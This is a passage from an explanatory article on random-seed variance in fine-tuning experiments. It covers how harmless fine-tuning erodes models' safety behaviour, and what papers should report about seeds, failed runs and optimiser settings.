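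Two control runs would make such tests easier to interpret. One applies the same fine-tuning to an unprotected model, as Qi and colleagues did, and the other trains the protected model on a harmless task. If the unprotected model doesn't become harmful either, the test provides no evidence about the safeguard.

#### Harmful scores after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, and the seed affects how much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

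Some of that gap is probably luck. If every answer were an independent draw, the highest and lowest of five equally harmful models would typically differ by four or five points, and this gap was the widest of many comparisons. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. A study with one seed could still get a smaller effect wrong. Sampling answers more randomly raised the smaller model's average harmful score, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run might have shown the opposite.

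The same problem affects measurements of other behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested fine-tuned models for cognitive biases, using three seeds. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

### What a paper should report

A paper should give the number of training seeds and, for generative models, the number of evaluations of each trained model. The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. Five or ten will usually produce a good model, but they can't show that failures are rare. If no run fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% with five runs, or 26% with ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a remedy cuts failures from 20% to 5%, a study needs about 75 runs with the remedy and 75 without it.

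Researchers should report how many runs failed and the baseline that defines failure. "Three of 25 runs failed, and the other 22 averaged 70%" is far more informative than a mean of 68% with a large standard deviation. Researchers can leave failed runs out of later analysis if they state the rule for excluding them and how many they excluded, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

The distribution of scores often has two peaks, so a plot or list of every run's score is better than a mean and standard deviation. Dodge and colleagues also released the training loss at every step for all 2,100 runs, and validation scores from at least 30 points in each run. Others can use such data to check whether a low score came from a stuck run, a diverged one or a model that learned the task badly.

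A paper should describe its optimiser in more detail than "we used Adam", as the history of BERTAdam shows. It should state whether bias correction was on, and give β₁, β₂, ε, the learning-rate schedule, the length of the warm-up in steps, the clipping threshold and the number format of the weights. It should list the learning rates tried for each method, including the baseline. It should also name the training program and its version, since Qi and colleagues got different results from two programs running nominally the same test.
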